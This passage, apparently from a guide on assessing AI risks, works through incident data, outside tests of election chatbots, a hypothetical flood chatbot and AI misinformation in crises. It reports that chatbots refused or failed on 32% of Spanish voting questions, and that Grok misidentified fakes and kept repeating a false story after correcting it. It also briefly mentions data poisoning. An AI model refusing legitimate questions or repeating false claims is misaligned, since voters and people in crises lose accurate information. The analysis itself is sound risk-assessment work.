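Suppose residents send 1,000 public reports in a season and 2% are deliberate lies. If staff notice half of these 20 lies and write up 40% of those they notice, they record 4 incidents. The next season, residents lie just as often, but a second night worker helps staff notice three-quarters of the lies, so they record 6. An analyst who fed these counts straight into a risk model would see a 50% rise and wrongly conclude that the threat was growing.

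Public databases rarely include figures for the first term, the number of uses. The consultancy RockCyber, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. If AI use grew by more than that, incidents per use fell. Totals also vary by source. *Emerging threats in AI* reproduces a chart from another index that lists 7,979 incidents for 2024, 34 times the AI Index's total for that year.

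The incidents also vary widely in size. Atherton's list has one entry for a scam network that used 15,500 web domains and another for a phone call in which a fake voice cost a family $13,000.

**Media selection.** Marchal and colleagues warn that dramatic or political cases may attract more coverage, while covert operations and minor harms go unreported. According to slides published by NIST, most incidents of harm from AI are never reported. The record also depends on what editors choose to research. Atherton became interested in AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 new incidents of political influence concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton discloses this and warns against treating such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur. The AI Incident Database charts which publications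 supply its reports and how long each incident took to be reported.

AI developers decide which cases to disclose and when. A developer that investigates thoroughly and reports everything can therefore look worse than one that barely investigates. Nobody has a complete view of how people use open-weight models.

**Uncertain attribution.** Many titles in the database contain "purportedly" or "allegedly" because nobody has proved that AI was involved. In April 2026, a purportedly AI-generated image misled authorities searching for an escaped wolf in Daejeon, South Korea, but an ordinary photo editor could have produced a similar picture. Chatbots can't reliably settle such questions. In March, the chatbot Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. Even if a chat log proves that someone consulted an AI system before a crime, it doesn't establish uplift, meaning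 that the answers made a difference.

### How outsiders can monitor a product in use

People outside a company can avoid some of these problems by asking a product a fixed set of questions and grading every answer. Because they ask the questions themselves, they know the total number of answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned such a test from the firm Dewey Digital. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the interim results.

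The testers put common voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. They took the wording from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races for the House, the Senate and state governorships. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers. In an October sample:

| Measure | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated on how to vote | 13.9% |
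| Could mislead a voter about how to vote, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| At least one clear factual error, all questions | 5.1% |
| Clear error or misleading claim, all questions | 10.9% |

The gap between the first two rows matters for a risk assessment because fewer than half of the faulty answers about voting could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave faulty answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. For questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

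In April, Anthropic described a banner on its website, Claude.ai, that directs people with voting questions to the nonpartisan service TurboVote. A test that records only the text of each answer would miss the banner. But the banner doesn't correct a wrong date in the answer above it, and people who use Claude through another company's app may never see it. Testers could ask the same questions on Claude.ai and through such an app on the same day, and record the text and the banner separately.

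Anthropic's own tests had produced much better results, largely because they measured other things. Two of its models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts, but that test measured whether they refused harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones. In another test, the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. Searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because information on the web can be wrong. In October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to inventing survey data, and Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found that the firm's polls had appeared in AI answers about 15 races.

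OpenAI had also prepared for the elections. According to Tech Policy Press, the company had announced a partnership with Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, to provide information on voting and registration. ChatGPT's error rate on voting questions was lower than Claude's or Copilot's, but the test can't show whether the partnership was the reason.

An error rate from a test isn't the rate that voters experience. The questions came from a search engine, and people may phrase things differently to a chatbot. The products also have very different numbers of users. If 90% of voters used a product with a 10% error rate and the rest used one with a 33% error rate, about 12% of the answers voters received would be wrong, although the two error rates average about 22%. The sponsor also included common attacks on Democratic candidates but no equivalent set for Republicans, so the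 test can't show whether the products handle the two differently.

Other tests gave different figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Forum AI used its own questions and tested four chatbots, including Grok, which the autumn test left out. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from the previous autumn and winter and found that chatbots sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. These results don't contradict one another, but the fall from 36% to 5.1% doesn't show progress. Measuring progress would require repeating the same questions with the same grading rules.

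To monitor the flood chatbot, a reporter at a local newspaper could ask it 40 fixed questions about roads and shelters each week and compare the answers with the official notices in force at that minute. Half the questions would use local names such as "the Dip". The reporter should use the page that residents see and save every answer, so that the city can check a disputed error against its own logs.

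## Assessing AI risks during a crisis

The methods described so far take days or months, but a flood may leave the city's team only a few hours. A crisis is a serious threat that forces people to make important decisions quickly and with uncertain information. It changes an AI system's risks even if the system stays the same.

During a flood, thousands of people who have never used the flood chatbot ask it for evacuation routes. The roads department knows less than usual about road conditions because its crews can't reach every street. The person on call is too busy answering the phone to keep checking the chatbot's answers against police reports. People also have more reason to submit false reports, since a burglar could empty a street by reporting rising water, which wouldn't work in dry weather.

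The gap in reliable information may be the most dangerous of these changes. In July 2024, a teenager murdered three girls in the English town of Southport, and riots followed. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of facts about the suspect had "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow" (cited in Stockwell, *Riot Starter*, 2026). A chatbot that always answers will fill such a gap with whatever its search finds.

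### Why the same error matters more in a flood

Disaster researchers split risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and *AI-Related Risk* by Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) applies this split to AI. They argue that defining risk only as probability combined with severity doesn't help enough in reducing it. Nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, but a government can reduce exposure by forbidding building nearby, or reduce vulnerability by preparing shelters. If exposure is high, even a minimal hazard can lead to disaster.

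Suppose the chatbot calls a closed underpass open for 45 minutes. On a dry day, the road is closed for resurfacing. In a severe flood, it is under water. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Dry day | Severe flood |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: duration of the wrong answer | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Exposure: drivers who ask about the underpass | 2 | 60 |
| Vulnerability: share who act on the answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
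| Vulnerability: chance of serious injury for each who acts | 1 in 100,000 | 18 in 10,000 |
| **Expected serious injuries** | **0.000006** | **0.032** |

The software fault is identical, but the expected harm is 5,400 times greater because exposure is 30 times higher and the chance of injury is 180 times higher. A test of the language model would give the same result on both days. The table includes the water under vulnerability rather than hazard.

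*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) adapts a fuller version of this framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. This version adds a fourth component, response, which covers existing measures that counteract a risk. It separates the intrinsic risk from the net risk that remains after those measures. If a barrier at the underpass stops nine drivers in ten, the flood's 0.032 expected injuries fall to 0.003. But the same storm may also keep the barrier crew busy elsewhere, in which case the barrier could stop fewer drivers.

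Each component has drivers, the individual factors that raise or lower it, and these can interact in several ways. In an aggregate interaction, separate drivers, such as a slow refresh and a false report about another road, each add to the risk. In a compounding interaction, drivers have a particular effect when combined. For example, a wrong answer is worse when the telephone line is busy, because a motorist who doubts the answer can't check it. In a cascading interaction, one driver triggers others. For example, a power cut disables the water gauges, so the roads department issues no closure and the chatbot keeps reporting that the road is open.

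*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), which uses the same model, bases likelihood on the balance between the drivers of a hazard and those of the response. A crisis tends to strengthen the first and weaken the second at the same time.

Novelli and colleagues developed their method because the EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories mainly by their type and field of use. The Act generally treats chatbots as limited-risk systems, which must tell people they are talking to a machine, and this category stays the same during a flood. Under the researchers' proposal, a system's category could change with the scenario. This describes the risk better, but a city would struggle to complete the paperwork for a new category during a flood. It would have to assess the flood scenario in advance and meet the stricter requirements all year.

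### Weighing the harm of a restriction

Restricting a system can create risks of its own, which Novelli and colleagues call ancillary risks. If the city switches off the chatbot's answers about roads, some residents will drive off with no information at all. To weigh such effects, the researchers use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wₓ) ÷ (C × Wᵧ)

Here *I* is how badly a restriction interferes with the value the system serves, and *C* is how important it is to protect a competing value in this situation. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general weights of the two values. A result below 1 favours the restriction.

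Novelli and colleagues apply Alexy's formula to the choice of legal risk categories, but the city could try using it to decide whether to switch off the road answers. Suppose the team gives access to information and physical safety equal general weights, and scores the other terms 1 for slight, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. If the static web page still works, switching off the answers interferes only slightly with access to information, while the danger to drivers is serious, so the result is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. If the page has crashed too, the interference is also serious, and the result is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, which favors neither option.

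These scores are judgements, with the same weaknesses as FMEA scores. The exercise is still useful because it shows that the case for switching off the chatbot depends heavily on whether residents have an alternative.

### Two hurried uses during the pandemic

In early 2020, hospitals were short of COVID-19 tests, and researchers rushed to build models that could diagnose the disease or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Wynants and colleagues reviewed these models in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The first version of the review, published in April 2020, covered 31 models. All were at high risk of bias, so their reported performance was probably too optimistic. A later update covered 606 models that predicted who would catch the disease or how it would progress. Of these, 545 were at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

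In a 2021 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Roberts and colleagues assessed COVID-19 models that used chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and examined the 62 that passed a quality check. None of the models in those 62 studies was fit for potential clinical use. One recurring problem was that developers took comparison images from a collection of scans of children aged one to five. A model could then appear to recognise COVID-19 when it had only learned to tell adults from children.

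These reviews assessed the quality of studies but did not measure harm to patients. A flawed published model can harm patients only if a hospital relies on it, and whether doing so is irresponsible depends on what the hospital knew and which checks it skipped. The clearer loss was researchers' effort, because those who built another few hundred weak models could have tested a handful of promising ones on patients from other hospitals.

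The second case involved a statistical model much simpler than most AI systems. In March 2020, the British government cancelled England's summer exams. Teachers gave each pupil an estimated grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to bring each school's grades into line with its results from earlier years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in previous exams. When Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Four days later, after protests, the government let pupils keep their teacher's grade if it was higher.

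Ofqual had a reason to adjust teachers' grades, which were generous. Once those grades counted, the share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. But the algorithm could lower a strong pupil's grade because earlier pupils at her school had done badly. It also left teachers' estimates unchanged in classes of five or fewer, which were too small for the statistics. Private schools have more such classes, and under the algorithm their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools.

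Ofqual had tested the algorithm by predicting the 2019 grades. Teachers hadn't ranked that year's pupils, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. The test therefore couldn't show what would happen when teachers ranked pupils wrongly. Haste doesn't fully explain the failure, because nearly five months passed between the cancellation of exams and the results, which was enough time to show pupils worked examples and ask whether they would accept a grade that depended on other pupils' results.

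### Is "ethics with urgency" practicable?

*Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (June 2020), by Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues, responded to the rush to use AI in the pandemic's first months. According to *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), a summary by CSER, a University of Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, the paper proposes three elements as a minimum: rapid foresight to anticipate risks, processes to ensure that systems behave as intended, and continuing independent ethical oversight. The researchers suggest that these steps could bring the benefits of AI sooner, because people would trust the technology more.

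It seems practical to anticipate failures quickly. A radiologist would have needed only minutes to ask where the comparison scans came from, and doing so could have prevented months of work on models that recognised children. A bus driver and a shelter volunteer could probably name several likely failures of the flood chatbot in an hour.

Checking behaviour is harder because it requires known answers. In a pandemic, researchers can wait for test results to see whether a model was right. During a flood, the team may not know which roads are open and so may be unable to grade the chatbot's answers about them.

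The exam case suggests that independent oversight can fail for reasons other than a lack of time. The Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts but would not accept the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual required. An organisation willing to be criticised can arrange oversight in a few weeks. In the first hours of a flood, however, the city can only call on a reviewer who has already agreed to be available.

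The claim that oversight needn't slow deployment is more plausible for long crises than for short ones. If a tool is useful for a year, a two-day review takes up about half a per cent of that time, and greater trust could easily make up for the delay. In a flood that lasts 36 hours, a one-day review takes up two-thirds of the time. For short crises, most of the review work has to happen beforehand.

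### AI information threats in fifteen crises

False information from other people's AI systems can also affect a crisis. In February 2026, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a study of this problem by Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, the researchers reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and simulated a security incident involving AI. They identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI information threats played a role.

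Stockwell sorts the threats by the stage at which AI affects the information:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | People use AI to make false evidence or inflammatory material | After the shooting of the US activist Charlie Kirk, people "enhanced" blurry FBI photos with AI tools, which altered the suspect's face and shirt |
| Spread | AI-written news sites and networks of fake accounts amplify a claim | After a car hit people at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, fake accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker |
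| Consumption | Chatbots repeat false claims to people who ask about the event | During the India–Pakistan conflict of 2025, the chatbot Grok identified old footage from a Sudanese airport as a strike on a Pakistani airbase |

The study also covers data poisoning, in which someone plants false material in the sources that AI models learn from.

In the Southport case, a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports the study's finding that someone had set up the site through a service that promotes AI-written content as a way to earn "passive income". The motive was therefore probably advertising money, not politics. Other people used AI to make songs urging listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker. Current research estimates that there are about 2,089 AI-generated "news"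 sites, in 16 languages.

In December 2025, gunmen attacked people at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network shared a deepfake image that appeared to show a survivor faking his injuries. The image drew more than 10 million views on social media and fed an antisemitic conspiracy theory that Israel had staged the attack. Grok wrongly identified a deepfake image of the shooting as authentic.

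Grok also repeated a made-up story that credited Edward Crabtree with disarming one of the attackers, which Ahmed al-Ahmed had done. Startup Daily reported that Grok later labelled the story fake but was still giving it as fact hours afterwards. One corrected answer is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has stopped making an error. After a correction, the flood team should ask the same question repeatedly in different words.

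### How much did AI change what happened?

Horton reports the study's finding that misleading AI content sometimes complicated police work, fuelled conspiracy theories and encouraged violence. The published examples are better evidence of what people saw than of what they did as a result. Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites an analysis of the Southport riots. It found that xenophobic AI material with violent narratives was three times more likely to be viewed than non-synthetic content. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that anyone joined a riot because of an AI-generated image.

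AI's role in creating and spreading the false name is also uncertain. A person can invent a name and post it in a minute without AI, and many people with large followings repeated this one. To estimate AI's uplift, researchers would need to know how far the rumour would have spread without Channel3Now.

The case closest to the flood chatbot comes from the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when Grok claimed that AI-generated videos of missile strikes on Israeli cities were genuine. According to Stockwell's submission, this made civilians who were looking for safe areas more uncertain. That seems likely, but he gives no example of someone who went to the wrong place. A stronger study would interview people who had asked a chatbot during the strikes.

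The figure of 15 crises doesn't show how often AI plays a part in crises, because the researchers looked only for those in which it did. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* quotes Stockwell telling the news agency Newseria that only about 4–5% of the disinformation in the European elections came from AI tools, and that there was no evidence of AI directly influencing an election result. The same small share could matter more in a riot or a flood, when people have much less time to check a claim than during an election campaign.

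### What the study recommends, and how AI helped

The study recommends that the UK government write a crisis response plan for AI information threats, with indicators to monitor and severity thresholds that trigger action. It also recommends that government and AI companies agree in advance on how to share data, and that chatbots show a prominent warning when someone asks about an unfolding event. It calls on the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to set up channels for sharing information about threats, and on Ofcom, the communications regulator, to examine the advertising money behind sites such as Channel3Now.

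The thresholds are probably the most useful idea for a city, because they settle in advance what people would otherwise argue about during a crisis. The warning is easy to add but may do little. A chatbot built for floods would show it almost every time someone used it, and residents would soon stop reading it.

National arrangements are still developing. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that the UK had no clear system for resolving uncertainty about information at high-pressure moments in its democracy. Chatham House's *In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation* (December 2026) called a new National Centre for Information Defence vital, but argued that the UK must also make better use of what it already has.

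AI also helped responders. After the Southport riots, a tool called SMART, which classifies social media posts, showed how quickly the false claims had spread and where in the UK they were concentrated. Stockwell told Newseria, in remarks reported by Poland Insight, that this made it possible to aim counter-messages at particular places. It isn't clear whether such messages prevented any violence. The flood team could use similar software to find the district where a false rumour about a shelter is spreading, then send a volunteer there with the correct address.

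In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can send links to a chatbot, which compares them with earlier fact-checks and passes unfamiliar claims to people. It handled more than 230,000 submissions about health during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another chatbot, DebunkBot, argues against conspiracy theories. In an experiment with 2,000 believers, conversations with it reduced their confidence in a theory by about 20%, and some of the reductions lasted two months. But DebunkBot relies on established facts, and in the first hours of a crisis there may be none. It would have been of little use in Southport before the police released accurate information about the suspect.

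### Rehearsing a crisis in a workshop

Scenario workshops let people practise for crises that haven't happened. The British think tank Demos and CETaS held a series of them for *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026). Epistemic security is a society's ability to produce and use reliable information. Experts worked through hypothetical crises using two methods from national security, red-teaming and scenario mapping. Scenario mapping traces how events could lead to one another. The experts then considered which interventions would help and identified seven promising areas for action.

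Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* describes a scenario that begins with a banking panic of unknown origin. People can't see their bank records, customer service lines are down, and deepfake reports are spreading online. By the end of the day, the national financial system is close to collapse.

The city could run a small version of this exercise in an afternoon. At 21:00 in the scenario, the organiser gives the team a fake video of the flood wall failing. By 21:10, 40 residents have asked the chatbot about it, and at 21:15 the engineer who could check the wall doesn't answer the phone. The team says what it would do, and someone records each decision and how long it took. The team then repeats the exercise with one change, such as a second engineer's number, to see whether it decides faster.

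Such exercises are good at exposing missing phone numbers and unclear authority, but they are weaker evidence that an intervention works, because the same experts imagine both the crisis and the public's reaction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes an attendee at another simulation who said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could plan for every contingency. The city doesn't need to, because the same procedure for withdrawing a faulty answer works whether a lie, a late notice or a software update caused the fault.

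### What the European advisers recommend

The European Commission's emergency coordination centre asked the EU's scientific advisers about AI in crisis management because nobody had comprehensively assessed its system-wide risks. Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues responded in December 2025 with a six-page statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management*. A longer evidence review, SAPEA's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* (2025), accompanied it. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), the review finds the most potential in standardised tasks with a lot of data. PEASEC, a German research group, reports that the review also calls for benchmarks and for supervised trials in test environments before deployment.

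PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* lists recommendations, including a formal technical assessment of AI tools and an inventory of those that public agencies may already be using. Before choosing AI, an organisation should consider what else it could do with the same money and staff, such as putting a second person on the telephone line.

The advisers also recommend that staff train with both AI and non-AI tools. Staff will need the non-AI tools if the city switches the chatbot off. The advisers also want humans to stay at the centre of decision-making. If the chatbot received 1,000 questions an hour during a flood, one person approving every answer would have 3.6 seconds for each. The person on call can realistically decide which topics the chatbot covers, but can't supervise its individual answers.

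### A rapid assessment in four stages

The city could combine these proposals with the earlier methods in four stages. Nobody has tested the sequence as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies:

| Stage | Timing | Main task | Tested so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Before the flood season | Prepare test questions, a fallback and stopping conditions | Partly: researchers have tried hazard analysis on other AI systems, and experts have rehearsed crises in workshops |
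| Triage | First two hours | Decide which topics the chatbot may answer | Only comparable decisions, in simulations |
| Stopping | Throughout the flood | Withdraw answers when a condition is met | Not with conditions set in advance; the withdrawal of the exam grades was improvised |
| Review | Within two weeks | Find out what went wrong and whom it affected | Yes, for other systems: the COVID-19 reviews found serious flaws, but after the models had been built |

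#### Preparation

The team writes test questions that include local names such as "the Dip", and checks that the static page can handle the traffic if everyone who would otherwise use the chatbot visits it instead. It names a person who may switch off any part of the service without asking permission. It also finds an independent reviewer, who could be someone who runs a similar service in another city and wants that service reviewed in return.

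Residents can prepare as well. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) recommends "prebunking", or showing people common fakes before they encounter them. In the autumn, the city could show residents an exaggerated video of flood damage and a false evacuation order, and tell them where genuine orders appear. It should not promise that they will be able to spot fakes by eye, because AI-generated images keep improving.

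#### Triage

When the city declares a flood, the person on call goes through the chatbot's topics instead of trying to assess the whole system. The likely decisions are already on paper:

| Topic | Worst result of an error | Can the city keep the information current? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open roads | Someone drowns | Only while notices arrive every 30 minutes | Show closures; call a road open only with a current notice |
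| Places in shelters | A family spends hours outside | Yes, if volunteers phone in every hour | Answer, with the time of the last count and a phone number |
| Evacuation | Someone stays too long or leaves by a dangerous route | Only the emergency services can | Show their exact words and nothing else |
| Dogs in shelters | A wasted journey | Yes, the rules rarely change | Answer as usual |

The person then checks a sample of answers. A small sample can reveal a gross failure but can't show that the service is safe. If 30 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 error-free answers. Software can send 300 questions in minutes, but someone has to know the correct answers, so the test should concentrate on roads that the police have just inspected.

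#### Stopping conditions

A stopping condition should be something the person on call can observe without a discussion. The city might withdraw all answers that call a road open if any of these occurs:

- The chatbot calls a road open after the police have closed it.
- No notice has arrived from the roads department for 30 minutes.
- The river passes the level at which closures have come too late in past floods.
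- The person on call has not confirmed for an hour that someone is watching the service.

The last condition matters because the only person who can stop the system may be asleep or helping a neighbour. Ordinary code outside the language model should enforce the condition automatically.

Residents then need the static page. In the severe flood from the earlier estimate, the chatbot's 5% error rate led to 0.27 expected injuries. If the page has a 1% error rate and residents use it in the same way, that falls to 0.054. But the same tired staff update the page by hand, and if its error rate also reached 5%, switching to it would not reduce expected injuries. The city should therefore test the page under flood conditions too.

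Restarting the service needs a stricter rule than stopping it. If one new notice were enough to restart it, the service could switch on and off all night, and residents wouldn't know which version to believe. The team could require an hour of regular notices, a clean set of test questions and a second person's agreement.

#### Review

The team saves the logs before any automatic deletion and interviews drivers, volunteers and the person on call while they still remember the night. It counts the wrong answers, looks for harm that nobody reported, and checks whether each stopping condition was met too early or too late. It also examines conditions that were never met, because the gauge or the person meant to report them may have failed.

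The reviewers should include someone who didn't run the service that night. They should also decide what happens to anything the team added in a hurry. If someone connected the chatbot to a neighbourhood group's messages at midnight because official notices had stopped, the team should remove the connection when the flood ends unless they assess it properly. Otherwise the burglar will have a second way into the system next time, one that isn't shown on the team's diagram.

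## Measuring what an assessment misses

Coverage is the share of relevant hazards, uses and affected groups that an assessment examines. It is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of what is relevant. The flood chatbot's team can still check for gaps in four ways: compare its findings with a published classification of risks, analyse the same system with different methods, compare its predictions with later incidents, and estimate the number of missed hazards from the overlap between independent teams' findings.

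### Five kinds of coverage

A single percentage would hide the gaps that matter, so the team should look at coverage of hazards, uses, groups, layers and time separately:

| Coverage of | Examined | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Wrong answers about roads | Questions that reveal where someone is sheltering |
| Uses | Residents asking for themselves | A volunteer copying answers onto a poster |
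| Affected groups | Drivers | Deaf residents |
| System layers | Accuracy of the answers | Effects on the city's other services |
| Time | Weekday afternoons before launch | Three in the morning during a flood |

The idea of layers comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. At the capability layer, evaluators test what an AI system produces. At the human interaction layer, they study what happens to people who use it. At the systemic impact layer, they study its effects on institutions, the economy or the environment. For the chatbot, evaluators could check whether an answer about the underpass is right, whether a driver believes it, and whether the city cuts its telephone line because most residents have stopped calling. They can work on all three layers at once.

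Counting topics, groups and times separately can still miss combinations of them. Suppose the team has four topics, five groups of residents and two times of day, which makes 40 combinations. It tests all four topics with confident smartphone users by day, tests road questions with the other four groups by day, and repeats the road questions with one group at night. The team has now tested every topic, group and time at least once, but only 9 of the 40 combinations. It doesn't know, for example, whether someone who reads only a minority language can find a shelter at night. Some combinations aren't worth testing, but the team should choose which ones to skip.

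Assessments often overlook the groups affected. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most safety evaluations ignore who the user is, although safety depends on it. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024) reviewed 21 studies of language models with human participants. Few set out to recruit a particular population. About half compared groups of users, but often only after the researchers had collected their data, when they could compare only the groups that happened to have taken part.

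### Comparing findings with a risk taxonomy

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into categories, which a team can use as a checklist. The largest collection of material for this is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository, first released in August 2024. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe how they built it, and the version of their paper from March 2026 gives these numbers:

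1. They searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, and found 17,288 records.
2. Software ranked the records by likely relevance. Two reviewers read titles and abstracts until relevant ones stopped appearing, which took 7,945 records. They left the other 9,343 unread.
3. They assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations from experts and the public added 31, for a total of 74.
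4. They copied out each document's categories and subcategories of risk in its authors' own terms, which produced 1,725 entries.
5. They took existing taxonomies, tried to sort the entries into them, and changed the categories until the relevant entries fitted.

The last step produced two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains. The repository keeps growing, so any figure for its size needs a date. The description in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) still gives just over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks.

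Some of the 1,725 entries describe the same risk. Slattery and colleagues call the entries "distinct", but their method has no step for merging duplicates. A framework that lists "privacy risks" with three types underneath can add four entries, and another framework with the same concerns can add four more. The reviewers managed to sort 1,506 entries by domain, an average of about 63 per subdomain. Wording is a poor guide to which entries match, because "privacy" concerns a model that leaks its training data in one framework and government surveillance in another.

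The number of entries on a subject is also a poor measure of its importance. Frameworks build on earlier ones, so the 74 documents aren't 74 independent opinions. The domain taxonomy itself began as a revision of a 2022 taxonomy that is among the most cited in the collection. And the repository doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is.

On average, the frameworks address only 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. A team using one as its checklist would typically miss two-thirds of the subdomains. Only 7% of the frameworks cover risks from interactions between AI systems, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems.

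The average of 8 may be somewhat too low. A single reviewer coded each entry and put it in the one subdomain that fitted best, even if several applied. A framework that discusses AI-written propaganda might therefore count as covering disinformation campaigns but not the pollution of public debate. Slattery and colleagues found that reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 documents when screening which to include, but they haven't tested whether people outside the project would sort the risks the same way.

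The flood team could go through all 24 subdomains in an afternoon. Most would remind the team of hazards it already knows, such as residents relying too much on the chatbot, but "Multi-agent risks" might help it find a new one. A resident's AI assistant could ask the chatbot about the underpass at 17:00, store the answer and repeat it at 19:00, an hour after the road closed. The chatbot's engineers could reduce this risk by giving every answer an expiry time that other software can read.

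Suppose the team has examined 14 subdomains, ruled out 6 as irrelevant and left 4 for later. It has covered 14 of the 18 relevant subdomains, or 78%. If a colleague then argues that two of the excluded subdomains are relevant, coverage drops to 14 of 20, or 70%, even though the team has done the same work. The easiest way to raise the score is to rule out more subdomains, so the team should write down a reason for each exclusion.

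Researchers have applied the same check to laws and policies. The MIT group worked with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to map more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of risks, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). Such a map can show which risks lawmakers have written about, but not whether their rules reduce those risks.

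### Why a complete checklist cannot prove complete coverage

A risk can be marked as covered when only a small part of it has been tested. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, found 95 evaluations of "representation and toxicity harms", which makes this look like the best-covered area in their review. But 23% of them measured bias through links between two genders and occupations, such as whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Several others considered only gender or skin colour, leaving out disability, age, religion, nationality and class.

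This is partly because developers reuse tests for new purposes. Researchers designed the Winogender and WinoBias benchmarks only to measure bias in how software works out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers now commonly use them to assess social bias in large generative models. The tests suited their original purpose, but a good score on them is almost no evidence of how a model treats older people, for example.

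A checklist also contains only what someone has already written down. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people know and understand the risks they test:

| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Example from the flood chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Known known: identified and confirmed | 170 | The chatbot calls a closed road open |
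| Known unknown: expected but not yet understood | 33 | Some wordings will confuse the search, but the team can't say which |
| Unknown known: documented or understood elsewhere, but overlooked here | 5 | Bus drivers say "the Dip", and the engineers have never heard the name |
| Unknown unknown: foreseen by nobody | 2 | None can be given in advance |

Some of this imbalance comes from studying benchmarks, since someone has to foresee a risk to write questions about it. The more avoidable problem is that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they leave out. Without that information, a reader can easily mistake a good score for evidence about risks that nobody tested.

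A taxonomy mainly helps with unknown knowns that someone has published. It wouldn't have led the team to "the Dip". The MIT repository excludes non-English documents and frameworks for a single sector or place, so it would omit even a detailed study of flood warnings. The team needs interviews to gather local knowledge.

A short list of misuses in an assessment may mean only that nobody spent long on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the unsolved problems at each stage of managing risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. It warns that an area where it lists few problems may be too little explored for anyone to state its problems clearly. It also reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

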